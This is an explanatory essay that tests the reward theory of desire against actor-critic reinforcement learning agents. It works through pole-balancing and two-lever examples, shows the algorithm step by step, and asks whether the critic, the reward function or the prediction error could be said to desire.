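# Motivation, pleasure and learning as separate parts of desire in actor-critic agents

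## What three roles do reward-based theories of desire unite?

Philosophers disagree about what it is to desire something, such as a cup of tea or the welfare of a child. One answer, the reward theory of desire, draws on the science of learning. Timothy Schroeder set it out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their view, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward in the sense used in the study of reinforcement learning, the process by which a system changes its own dispositions in response to a reward signal. Computer programs can also learn this way, so the theory bears on artificial agents. One common design, the actor-critic agent, has one part that chooses actions and another that evaluates them.

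The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't do so right away, she will feel the urge to. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant. If she gets the tea in a café she has never tried before, she also becomes a little more likely to go back there next week, whether or not she thinks it through.

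Nora's desire for tea has three roles. Its motivational role is to move her to get tea. Its hedonic role is to cause pleasure when she seems to have tea and displeasure when she seems not to. Its learning role is to make getting tea the kind of event that changes her later dispositions. The learning role differs from the other two in that people don't learn the word "desire" by hearing about reinforcement.

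For each of the three roles, there is a theory that identifies desire with that role alone. According to the action-based theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. According to the pleasure-based theory, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the outcome seems to obtain and displeasure when it seems not to. According to the learning-based theory, it is to use one's representations of the outcome to drive reward-based learning. Other philosophers tie desire to judgements of goodness or to patterns of attention.

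Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the action-based theory the main dogma about desire and say that most philosophers since Hume have assumed it. They list as another dogma the idea, found in neuroscience, that the brain's reward system is the key to desire. One objection to the action-based theory is that people can be disposed to do things they don't want to do, such as stutter. Adding the clause about belief deals with stuttering, but not obviously with Radioman, a character whom the philosopher Warren Quinn invented and Pober (2024) discusses in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. Radioman turns on every radio he finds, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. People also want things that no action of theirs could secure, such as never having been born, or a committee deciding in their favour regardless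 of what they do.

According to *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his strongest objection to the action-based theory is that intentions and habits also move people, so the power to move someone can't be what distinguishes desires. Against the pleasure-based theory, he argues that in mild depression pleasure fades more than desire does. The reviewer finds this argument less persuasive because the philosophers who explained action by pleasure mostly had momentary wants in mind, while Schroeder is talking about long-lasting ones.

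### Which desires the theory defines

*Utility Comparisons Naturalized* (Vlaovic 2006), a thesis that Schroeder supervised, reproduces Schroeder's 2004 formula. To have an intrinsic desire that P is to use one's capacity to represent P, in perception or in thought, "to constitute P as a reward". P is a state of affairs, such as Nora drinking tea soon. The formula for aversion replaces "reward" with "punishment". Arpaly and Schroeder's 2014 formula, which Pober quotes, is shorter. To have an intrinsic desire regarding P's being the case "is to constitute P as a reward".

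An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. If Nora walks to the shop only because it has tea, her desire to walk there is instrumental. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Arpaly and Schroeder add realizer desires, which aim at a particular instance of something one wants intrinsically, as when a person who wants to be tolerant wants not to yell at the drunk under the window. They define only intrinsic desire because they think intrinsic desires produce the other two kinds by combining with beliefs.

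This restriction matters more than it first seems to. Desires for food vary with appetite, and Schroeder classes them as instrumental. On his account, a hungry person's intrinsic desire is for a bodily balance of sugar, salt and so on, which the hypothalamus monitors without the person's knowing. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants more than that for its own sake. The objection is fair, but it challenges how Schroeder classifies examples more than the formula itself, since one could keep the formula and count the desire for the roll as intrinsic, even though it comes and goes.

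The formula is also about standing desires. A standing desire is one that a person has even while it plays no part in what they are thinking, feeling or doing, whereas an occurrent desire is active at the moment. In an example of Vlaovic's, Ali wants his wife to become prime minister of Canada, and he still wants this in deep sleep or even in a coma, when he isn't representing anything to do with her. If desire required an actual thought of the outcome, or an actual signal in the brain, Ali would stop wanting this every night. So for Schroeder, to desire P is to have a mind organised so that representations of P, if they occur, will contribute to reward signals. Pober compares this to a light bulb wired to a switch. Flipping the switch corresponds to representing P, and the light corresponds to the learning signal. The desire corresponds to the wiring, which is there even when the light is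 off.

In a reward-based theory, a desire is strong if representing its object has great power to change connections in the brain, and weak if it has little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who may be readier to act for a child's good when cheerful and wide awake than when low and sleepy. It would be strange to conclude that the sleepy parent wants the child's good less. The theory avoids this conclusion because it treats action as only an effect of desire, so readiness to act can vary while the desire stays constant.

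### What "constitute as a reward" means

Schroeder defines an event as a reward for an organism if representations of that event tend to contribute to a reinforcement signal, in the sense used by computational theories of reinforcement learning. A reinforcement signal is an event that causes a particular, mathematically describable kind of learning, in which the strength of connections between units changes. In animals the units are neurons, but Schroeder adds that nothing in learning theory rules out quite different, even inorganic, units.

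Vlaovic follows the process through a case. Khan wants, for its own sake, that the United States abolish the death penalty. Before there is any news, her brain already carries a prediction of how far events will satisfy this desire; call its value *x*. Then she learns that an abolition bill has passed. Her sensory and association cortex represent the fact, and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, classes it as rewarding to some degree *y*. Another structure, probably the nucleus accumbens, computes the difference:

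*z* = *y* − *x*

That difference reaches two neighbouring brainstem structures, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. They release dopamine across much of the brain, including the regions that control movement and those that Schroeder takes to produce pleasure, and the dopamine alters neural connections there.

Put in some made-up numbers. If Khan's brain predicted 0.25 and the news is worth 1, the signal is 0.75. If she had been certain of the result, prediction and outcome would match and the signal would be zero, though she wants abolition no less than before. So a desire can't simply be the signal. It has to be the standing arrangement by which the news would count on the "received" side of the subtraction. (Pober thinks that Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong side and ties desire to the predicted value.)

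A reward in this technical sense requires no effort, whereas a prize usually goes to someone who has worked for it or deserves it. A person can also win a prize without knowing it, but an agent must register a technical reward, consciously or not, because only a representation of the event contributes to the reward signal.

A reward in the technical sense is also not a pleasant feeling. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, cites a 1991 experiment in which hospitalised heroin addicts received an undisclosed dose of morphine early in the week and could earn the same dose on Thursday and Friday by pressing a lever three thousand times within forty-five minutes. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which subjects in a separate study had rated as worthless, but not for saline. Tan concludes that the dose was a reward without being a pleasure. The lever-pressing shows only that the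 addicts were motivated without pleasure. The morphine plausibly drove a learning signal too, given how it acts on the reward system, but the lever-pressing doesn't show this.

Schroeder appeals to common sense to connect the technical notion of reward with desire. The best way to reward someone is to find out what she really wants and give her that, and a classic way to fail is to give her what you would like yourself. People also work for rewards as they work for what they want, and both please them when they come. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects a slide between the everyday meaning of "reward", which is getting something one desires, and the technical meaning in learning theory. If these are different things, a discovery about one needn't be a discovery about the other. That seems right, so the parallels from common sense can make the theory look less strange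 but can't establish it, and the case for it has to come from evidence about the brain.

### Dretske, Morillo and the step to learning

Before Schroeder's book, Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an organism's desires determine which states of affairs drive its reward-based learning. On his view, if an animal wants water, water will reinforce whatever it did to get it. He didn't develop this into a full theory of desire, and his account leaves open whether wanting water consists in anything more.

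Carolyn Morillo supplied the method in work from 1990. She argued that desires must be distinct from actions because they explain actions in a non-trivial way, and she looked to neuroscience to find what provides that explanation. She held that episodes of pleasure are identical with the reward system's releases of dopamine, and that action originates in these releases together with beliefs. She concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, since pleasure does what desire is supposed to do.

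Like Morillo, Schroeder thinks that a single neural structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, is the common cause of the things people associate with desire. But Morillo thinks this system's activity is pleasure, while Schroeder thinks it is a learning signal and pleasure is one of its effects.

The evidence on this point favours Schroeder, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of work published between 1985 and 2003. Reward-system activity coincides with pleasure, and stimulating the system with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure, but both would be true whether the activity was pleasure itself or only a cause of it. However, some drugs cause pleasure independently of the system, and rats that have lost their reward systems still show enjoyment of tastes.

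### The common-cause argument

With that in place, Schroeder's main argument for human beings runs roughly as follows.

1. "Desire" names a natural kind, that is, a category whose members share an underlying nature that science can discover. Desires are whatever in fact causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with wanting.
2. In human beings a single structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, is the normal cause of pleasure and an important cause of voluntary action. Pleasure and action have much less influence on each other.
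3. The activity of this structure is neither movement nor pleasure. It is the production of a signal for reward-based learning.
4. So to desire P is for the reward system to have the organisation by which representations of P contribute to that signal. Action and pleasure are typical effects of desire and no part of what it is.

The claim about a single structure rests on evidence from anatomy and illness. The regions that select movements receive perception and belief from the cortex and dopamine from the reward system. Severe Parkinson's disease destroys the dopamine cells that serve action, and in extreme cases leaves the patient completely paralysed. Tan stresses that such patients can't get moving again by drawing on their beliefs about what it would be best to do, which suggests that belief isn't enough without the reward system. A second review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In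 Praise of Desire*, argues, in response, that all desires might need the dopamine system to produce action without all of them being located there.

The main evidence that the activity is a learning signal comes from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues. They found that dopamine neurons fire at a low baseline rate and speed up or slow down according to the difference between the reward an animal gets or now expects and the reward it was predicting. A system that improves by trial and error needs exactly this quantity. More evidence comes from a 2001 study by Bao, Chan and Merzenich, which both Vlaovic and Tan describe. When the experimenters played rats a tone and then stimulated their reward system, the rats' auditory cortex rewired itself to process that frequency better. When they blocked the dopamine receptors in the auditory cortex, no rewiring occurred. The signal's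 effect on the rats' hearing need not have involved pleasure or movement.

Tan separates the signal from the learning to explain why learning isn't just another effect of desire, like action and pleasure. Desire goes with the production of a signal that can cause learning, whether or not any learning follows. This helps only if dopamine release is correctly described as a learning signal, which scientists dispute. The psychologist Kent Berridge thinks the same system makes stimuli attractive, a kind of "wanting" that he distinguishes from "liking", and this makes its function look much more like motivation. The signal also tracks reward too loosely to fully support the argument. The reviewer of Schroeder's book notes that it responds to novelty and uncertainty as well as to reward, and that some 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire to unpleasant stimuli such as pain.

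### Water, H2O and desire

To justify the move from "this causes the familiar effects" to "this is desire", Schroeder relies on an account of kind terms that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam worked out in the 1970s. Water is the standard example. People recognise water because it is clear, wet and drinkable, and those features fix what the word refers to. But being H2O is what makes something water, and it explains the other features. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical make-up. Most philosophers agree with him that the liquid isn't water.

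*Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (Neil the Ethical Werewolf, 2005), a blog post by the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, clearly explains the reward-based theory's comparison of desire with water, though it argues against the theory. On this theory, moving and pleasing people are part of the stereotype by which people identify desire, just as wetness and clarity are part of the stereotype of water. The theory holds that the hidden nature that explains the stereotype of desire is the capacity to contribute to a reward or punishment signal.

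The comparison with water explains why Schroeder can accept a result that sounds absurd. If action and pleasure are only part of the stereotype of desire, a creature could want sunny days but do nothing about them, and feel no better in sunshine and no worse under cloud. It would need only to represent sunny weather and learn from it in the right way. Sinhababu thinks this gets desire backwards, and that creatures that act and rejoice as humans do but can't be conditioned by rewards would plainly have desires. Anyone who shares his reaction will probably reject the claim that "desire" works like "water", since everything surprising in the conclusion comes from that premise. Arpaly and Schroeder set a fairly low bar for a natural kind, requiring only that scientists find it useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena.

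The method can fail, as Paul Griffiths, who pioneered it for the emotions, accepted. A search for the cause behind a stereotype may turn up two unlike things where people had assumed one, as happened with jade, a single name for two different minerals. Griffiths thought science should then stop treating the word as the name of a kind, and he drew that conclusion about "emotion". Schroeder's argument avoids the same conclusion about "desire" only because, as he reads the evidence, the search ends in a single place in the human brain. Evolution happened to make the source of learning influence both movement and pleasure. An engineer who builds a learning agent doesn't have to copy that arrangement, and can give the choice of actions to one component and the learning signal to another, and leave out anything resembling pleasure. If no single structure causes all three effects, it is unclear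 which part of such an agent, if any, does the desiring.

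## How does an actor-critic agent divide learning from acting?

An actor-critic agent chooses actions with one component and produces the learning signal with another. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, begins with a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation, and responds with an action. The environment then returns a new state and a single number, the reward.

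One of their examples is balancing a pole hinged to a cart that runs along a track. The state might consist of the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is tipping. The actions are pushes on the cart. The reward is −1 at a failure, when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart runs off the track, and 0 at every other step.

The reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers, is outside the agent. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas explains that the environment covers everything the agent can't change at will, often including parts of its own body. In machine learning, a researcher writes the reward function to specify what the agent should achieve, but not how. For example, a reward of −1 for a fall doesn't specify when to push. Sutton and Barto recommend using rewards only to specify the goal, because a chess program rewarded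 for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

The policy, or actor, maps the current state to a probability for each action. A common way to build one is to store a number, called a preference, for each action in each state. The soft-max rule then turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(H(a)) / (sum of exp(H(b)) over all available actions b)

Here H(a) is the preference for action a, π(a) is the probability of choosing it, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The action with the highest preference gets the highest probability, and every action has a probability above zero. Only differences between preferences matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. "Preference" is a technical term here, and a preference of 3 doesn't mean that the action has earned a reward of 3 or that the agent predicts one.

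### Value and discounting

Rewards can come long after the actions that led to them. A clumsy push may leave the pole leaning, and the fall may come thirty steps later. For this reason the objective in reinforcement learning is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, and not just the next reward. In most versions later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

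R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes at the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and about 0.39 if it comes at the tenth step. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 10. In pole balancing, a fall ten steps away makes the return about −0.39, while a fall fifty steps away makes it about −0.006, so the agent does best by putting off the fall as long as possible.

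The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to its present policy. Haas illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee. Suppose drinking brings a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent always grinds, brews and drinks in three steps. Then having a full cup has a value of 1, having ground beans 0.9, and having whole beans 0.81. If the agent's policy were to grind the beans and then walk away, having whole beans and having ground beans would both have a value of 0. So a state's value depends on what the agent would do from then on, and it can change even if the beans and the reward function stay the same.

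The value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of these values. Temporal-difference learning corrects this estimate by comparing one prediction with the next, instead of waiting until the whole return is in. Haas borrows an example from Sutton about the weather. On Monday the forecast for Saturday is a 90 percent chance of rain, and on Tuesday it is 60 percent. A temporal-difference learner lowers the Monday prediction on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday.

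### The algorithm line by line

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two components of this kind, which they described as neuronlike elements, to balance a pole on a movable cart. An "associative search element" held and adjusted the control rule, and an "adaptive critic element" used the failure signal to learn a moment-to-moment evaluation of the control decisions. Sutton and Barto also list a 1977 paper by Witten as an early example.

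The one-step algorithm in Sutton and Barto's textbook is short. In its simplest form the agent keeps one table of preferences, H, and one table of value estimates, v, both of which can start at zero. The designer picks a step size for the critic and another for the actor, which set how far each table moves in response to an error. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Draw an action A from the policy's probabilities for the current state S.
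2. Take the action, and receive the reward R and the next state S′.
3. Compute the prediction error, δ (delta): δ = R + γ·v(S′) − v(S). If the episode has ended, v(S′) is 0.
4. Update the critic: v(S) ← v(S) + (critic's step size) × δ.
5. Update the actor. For the action taken, H(S,A) ← H(S,A) + (actor's step size) × I × δ × (1 − π(A)). For every other action b, H(S,b) ← H(S,b) − (actor's step size) × I × δ × π(b).
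6. Multiply I by γ, make S′ the current state and go back to line 1.

The factor I starts each episode at 1 and is multiplied by γ at every step, so later steps change the policy less. It is easy to leave out, and Sutton and Barto credit Thomas (2014) with first noticing that it is needed in discounted tasks with episodes.

Line 3 is the same kind of subtraction as in Khan's case, except that the "received" side is now the reward that has just come in plus the discounted estimate for the agent's new state. A step can therefore produce an error even when its reward is zero.

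In pole balancing, an action often becomes more probable even though it earns no reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate is −0.8 for a state in which the pole is leaning badly and −0.3 for one in which it is nearly upright. A push that moves the pole from the first state to the second earns a reward of 0, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.3) − (−0.8) = 0.53, so the push becomes more probable the next time the pole leans that way. Without the critic, the agent would get information about the push only much later, when the pole fell or stayed up, and that outcome would depend on hundreds of pushes.

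Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, which starts from the actor-critic interpretation of the brain's dopamine system, points out that the single error has two uses. A positive error means that the critic's estimate of the state's value was too low. It also means that the chosen action was worth more than the average in that state, so the actor would improve the policy by choosing it more often.

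Larger agents replace the tables with neural networks or other functions that have adjustable parameters. The actor has a list of parameters θ, the critic has a separate list w, and lines 4 and 5 become:

w ← w + (critic's step size) × δ × ∇v(S,w)

θ ← θ + (actor's step size) × I × δ × ∇ln π(A|S,θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, which lists how quickly the quantity after the symbol would rise if each parameter rose slightly. Moving θ a little in the direction of the actor's gradient makes the action just taken more probable. A positive error moves θ in that direction, and a negative error moves it the opposite way. With the soft-max table, the gradient of ln π(A) is 1 − π(A) for the preference of the action taken and −π(b) for the preference of each other action b, which gives line 5.

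### An agent with two levers

A minimal actor-critic example has one state and two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Each pull ends the episode, so the next state's value is always 0 and the factor I stays at 1. Both preferences and the value estimate start at 0, the critic's step size is 0.5 and the actor's is 1. At first, the agent pulls each lever with probability 0.5.

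Suppose the agent happens to pull left. The updates are:

δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1

v = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

H(left) = 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

H(right) = 0 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

The soft-max rule turns these preferences into a probability of about 0.73 for left. If the agent pulls left again and gets the same reward of 1, the error is only 0.5 because the critic's estimate is already 0.5. The estimate then rises to 0.75, the preferences move to about 0.63 and −0.63, and the probability of left rises to about 0.78.

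If the third pull goes to the right, the reward is 0 and the error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The estimate falls to 0.375. The preference shifts from right to left, and the probability of left rises to about 0.92. This unrewarded pull changes the policy more than the second success did, because the expected reward had already risen to 0.75.

If the agent had kept pulling only the left lever, the errors would have halved each time (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on) and the probability of pulling left would have levelled off at about 0.81. Once the critic predicts the reward, further rewards of the same size have almost no effect on the policy. But the policy still favours left by about four to one, much as Khan's desire would survive news that she fully expected.

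### Three interventions

We can edit one component of this agent and leave the others alone, which no experimenter can do as cleanly with a brain. We could start with the agent as it was after the two left pulls, when its value estimate was 0.75 and its probability of choosing left was 0.78.

If learning is switched off, so that the agent runs only lines 1 and 2, deleting the critic doesn't change the agent's choices. It still pulls left about 78 times in every hundred, because line 1 depends only on the preferences. Deleting the reward function makes no difference either. If the rewards were swapped, so that the right lever gave 1 and the left gave 0, the agent would keep pulling left just as often and receive nothing for it. This illustrates Sutton and Barto's remark that the policy "alone is sufficient to determine behavior". They add that a value function may help in learning the policy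 but isn't needed to select actions.

The result depends on when the critic is removed. If it had been missing from the start, the error would have been 1 for both left pulls, and the probability of left would have reached about 0.82 instead of 0.78. The critic therefore affected the preferences during learning, but the next choice depends only on the current preferences, however they were learned.

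In the two-lever agent, losing the error signal ends learning but doesn't affect movement. In the human cases on which Schroeder's common-cause argument relies, however, severe Parkinson's disease can take away movement itself. Dayan also points out that animals work faster for one outcome when a cue predicts reward, even a different one, whereas the standard reinforcement learning model doesn't represent the speed or force of an action. So the agent is a good test of whether the roles can be separated, but it doesn't reliably show how separate they are in animals.

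The opposite edit is to reset the preferences to 0 and keep the critic. The agent now pulls each lever half the time. Its value estimate is still 0.75, but the true value of the state has dropped to 0.5, since half of the pulls bring a reward of 1. If learning is off, the estimate stays at 0.75 and doesn't make the agent favor the rewarded lever. If learning is on, the estimate drifts towards the new policy's results while the policy relearns to pull left. The critic can't restore the old policy directly because it never stored it.

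The remaining intervention is to keep the critic, discard the preferences, and try to choose a lever using the value estimate alone. This fails because the critic rates only states, and the single state here is rated 0.75 whichever lever the agent is about to pull. *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a book chapter on machine learning and suffering, explains that an agent with state-values can pick the action that leads to the best state if it also has a model of where its actions lead, but without a model it needs action-values, which rate each action in each state.

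Even a model of where the levers lead wouldn't be enough here, since both end the episode. The agent would need to predict the rewards. A critic that learned action-values would do that, with estimates approaching 1 for left and 0 for right, and some agents choose their actions directly from such estimates. According to *Lecture 4b*, a set of university lecture slides (Poupart, 2025), Q-learning learns action-values but has no explicit policy, the plain policy-gradient method has no explicit value function, and actor-critic methods have both.

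So the agent's knowledge that left is better, if it is knowledge, lies entirely in its preferences, but not as a prediction. Preferences of 0.63 and −0.63 have the same effect as preferences of 1,000.63 and 999.37, and neither pair encodes the left lever's reward of 1. With rewards of 10 and 0 and a much smaller step size, the agent could have learned the same preferences.

### The critic as a baseline

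Subtracting the critic's estimate from the reward can help even if the critic can't tell one lever from the other. It might look harmful, since a large enough estimate would make the error for a left pull negative, and the agent would then become less likely to pull that lever, which is the better one.

A baseline is any quantity b(s) that the algorithm subtracts from the return when it updates the actor. Sutton and Barto prove that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged provided that it doesn't vary with the action. In a state s, the policy takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the baseline then contributes −b(s) × ∇ln π(a|s) to the update. Leaving aside the minus sign and the step size, the average contribution is the sum over actions of:

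π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇ln π(a|s)

The gradient of a logarithm, ∇ln π, equals ∇π/π, so the probability in front cancels and leaves the sum of b(s) × ∇π(a|s). Since b(s) is the same for all the actions, it can move outside the sum:

b(s) × (sum of ∇π(a|s)) = b(s) × ∇(sum of π(a|s)) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is 0. A change in the parameters that makes some actions more probable makes the others less probable by the same total amount, so the changes still add up to zero when they are all multiplied by the same number.

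We can check this by hand with the two-lever agent. The table shows how much the preference for left changes after a single pull under four baselines, when both levers have a probability of 0.5 and the actor's step size is 1.

| Baseline | Change after a left pull | Change after a right pull | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.25 |
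| 1,000 | −499.5 | +500 | +0.25 |

The average is the same in every row, but the spread varies. With a baseline of 0.5, which is the true value of the state under this policy, either pull raises the preference for left by the same amount. With a baseline of 1,000, a single pull makes the agent choose one lever practically forever, and that lever is as likely to be the wrong one as the right one. The proof is about the average over possible pulls from a given policy, but the agent makes only one pull before its policy changes.

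A good baseline therefore makes learning faster and steadier. Sutton and Barto tested this on a task with ten levers whose average rewards clustered around 4. Without a baseline, nearly every pull produced a positive signal, even a pull of a bad lever, and the agents found the best lever much less reliably over 1,000 steps. In a separate test, an agent had to move along a short corridor where every position looked the same to it. Learning was much faster with a learned baseline, using a policy step size sixteen times as large as the best one without it.

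The proof covers only part of what the critic does. Line 3 uses the critic both to subtract v(S) and to add γ·v(S′). The subtracted estimate is a baseline, but the added one isn't, because the next state depends on which action the agent took. Using the estimate for a later state to correct the estimate for an earlier one is called bootstrapping, and Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value function used this way. By that strict usage, the two-lever agent runs an actor-critic algorithm, but its value function is only a baseline because no state follows a pull.

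Because the critic bootstraps, its mistakes can change what the policy learns. Suppose that neither lever brings an immediate reward, but the left lever leads to a room where the next step always brings a reward of 1, and the right lever leads to an empty room. Let γ be 0.9 and the estimate for the starting state 0.45. If the critic rates the rewarding room at 1 and the empty room at 0, a left pull gives an error of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 and a right pull gives −0.45. If the ratings are swapped, the errors change sign, and the actor learns to pull right until visits to the two rooms have corrected the critic. In the meantime, the agent learns to approach the empty room because of a mistaken prediction.

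Sutton and Barto compare the critic's effect on the actor to conditioned reinforcement in animals, where a stimulus that reliably predicts a reward itself comes to reinforce behaviour. Money is their example for people. Similarly, the actor changes its preferences when the critic's estimate of its prospects improves, before any reward has come.

### Which components act and which learn

The table lists the parts of the one-step algorithm. The reward function belongs to the environment, and the rest belong to the agent.

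| Component | What it reads | What it outputs | When the agent needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | What happened at this step | The received reward, R | Learning |
| Policy (actor) | The current state | A probability for each action | Both. Its probabilities select the action and also enter its own update |
| Value function (critic) | The current state and the next state | An estimate of the return from each | Learning |
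| Prediction error | R, γ and the critic's two estimates | One number, δ | Learning |
| Critic's update | δ and the critic's step size | A new value estimate for the current state | Learning |
| Actor's update | δ, the action taken, its probability, the factor I and the actor's step size | New preferences for the current state | Learning |

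## Which part of the agent treats something as a reward?

The reward theory requires the agent's own representations of an outcome, such as an upright pole, to contribute to the learning signal. A component can matter a lot for learning without meeting this condition. The critic is the natural candidate for the learning role, since it evaluates while the actor only acts. For the critic and each of its rivals, then, we need to know what it contributes to learning and whether it represents any outcome.

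### The critic and its rivals

In the two-lever agent, the critic serves only as a baseline and can't tell one lever from the other, but it does more in longer tasks. The error of 0.53 for the push that brought a leaning pole nearly upright came entirely from the critic's ratings. The agent's own representation of a nearly upright pole therefore contributed to the learning signal, which is close to what the reward theory requires. However, the critic rates such states highly only because punishment is further off in them. If the designer removed the punishments and left learning on, the ratings would drift to zero. The critic's estimate therefore resembles an instrumental desire to keep the pole upright in order to avoid punishment, not the intrinsic desire that the reward theory defines.

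The reward number determines which way the agent learns, and it alone explains why the two-lever agent comes to favour the left lever. But the number doesn't represent any particular outcome. In pole balancing, the agent receives −1 when the pole tips too far and also when the cart runs off the track, and a chess program could receive the same −1 for losing a game. In Khan's case, the number corresponds to *y*, the degree to which her orbitofrontal cortex classes the news as rewarding, but she wants the death penalty abolished, not a high value of *y*.

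The reward function assigns numbers to outcomes. If we replaced it with one that gave −1 whenever the pole stood upright, the same actor and critic would learn to let the pole fall. The reward function is the component most like the standing arrangement that Schroeder identifies with desire, or the wiring in Pober's light bulb comparison.

The problem is that the reward function doesn't use the agent's representations. In a simulation, it is a few lines of code that compare the pole's angle with a limit. The code uses the simulator's own angle variable, while the agent receives a separate copy as part of its state. If a fault corrupts the agent's copy so that the agent registers a fall while the pole is standing, the reward function will not punish the agent. By contrast, if Khan reads a false report that the abolition bill has passed, her brain will produce a positive signal, because the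 signal depends on what she represents and not on what happened.

The prediction error is the learning signal, and it may also represent something. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) attributes metarepresentation, often considered a sophisticated achievement, to this simple signal, which rats and perhaps insects have. Metarepresentation is the representation of a representation, and a 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, explains it with a price tag. Remarking that the price is lower than last week counts as metarepresentation because it describes the tag's content, whereas remarking that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag describes a representation but not its content.

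According to Shea, the prediction error has two contents. Its descriptive content is that the agent's estimate of the average reward for an action differs by a certain amount from the reward it has just received. Its other content is an instruction to revise the estimate up or down in proportion to that difference. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, a later discussion of Shea's account, describes the actor-critic system as having no component that represents causes, only a single estimate of the reward to expect from a behaviour. On this description, the error indicates how inaccurate that estimate is.

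If Shea is right, the error represents something about the agent's prediction, which is not the kind of content the reward theory needs. An error of 0.53 has the same kind of content whether it follows a push of the cart or a sip of tea, and it represents neither the pole nor the tea.

### Tan's argument that a pole balancer has desires

Tan, in an undergraduate thesis at Brown University (2019), argues that an actor-critic pole balancer can represent things as rewards, and therefore can plausibly have desires. For the account of representation, Tan turns to Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, who holds that an internal state gets its content from the part it plays in performing the system's tasks. Tan takes three conditions from the book:

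1. The system produces an outcome robustly, that is, from a range of starting points and in a range of external conditions.
2. Some process, such as learning from feedback, has stabilised the production of that outcome, so that it isn't an accident.
3. Components inside the system correlate with conditions that matter for the outcome, and the system exploits these correlations to achieve it.

Tan illustrates robustness with experiments in which people reached for a target that moved while their hand was in motion. They corrected their reach and touched the target. A trained pole balancer also adjusts, pushing the cart left or right depending on how the pole tilts. An agent that always pushed right could keep the pole up only if the hinge stopped it from tipping left.

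Requiring a stabilising process rules out cases like a mechanised ball that bounces around a box until it leaves through a hole by chance. The ball may always get out in the end, but nothing has shaped its movements towards the hole. The pole balancer does have a stabilising process, because positive errors strengthen the agent's tendency to make the push it has just made, and negative errors weaken it. Shea also counts natural selection and, for organisms, contribution to survival as stabilising processes.

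Shea allows deliberate design to take the place of a stabilising process. His example is a robot that can find its way to a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up. Learning from feedback would not stabilise that behaviour, but the robot still has a clear task. By this standard, both learning and design make keeping the pole upright the pole balancer's task. Shea adds that a function based on design depends on the designer's mental states, so it can't explain where content originally comes from.

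Tan's argument depends mostly on the third condition. According to Shea's definition, a component carries exploitable information about the environment if its being in a certain state reliably raises or lowers the probability that something in the environment is in a certain state. Tan applies this to the prediction error. If the error is 0.5, then the probability that the reward exceeded the estimate by 0.5 is 1, since the agent calculated the error by subtracting the estimate from the reward. The agent also exploits this correlation by raising the estimate when the error is positive and lowering it when the error is negative.

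Tan denies that the error instead represents the gap between the reward and the action's true average payoff. Individual rewards usually differ from the true average even when the agent's estimate is perfect, so Tan argues that this gap would give no reason to revise the estimate. But this objection also applies to the gap between the reward and the agent's own estimate. Suppose a lever gives 1 on half of its pulls and 0 on the others. An estimate of 0.5 is correct, yet every pull produces an error of 0.5 or −0.5 and the algorithm changes the estimate each time. A better reason for Tan's conclusion is that the algorithm calculates the error from the estimate and never has access to the true average.

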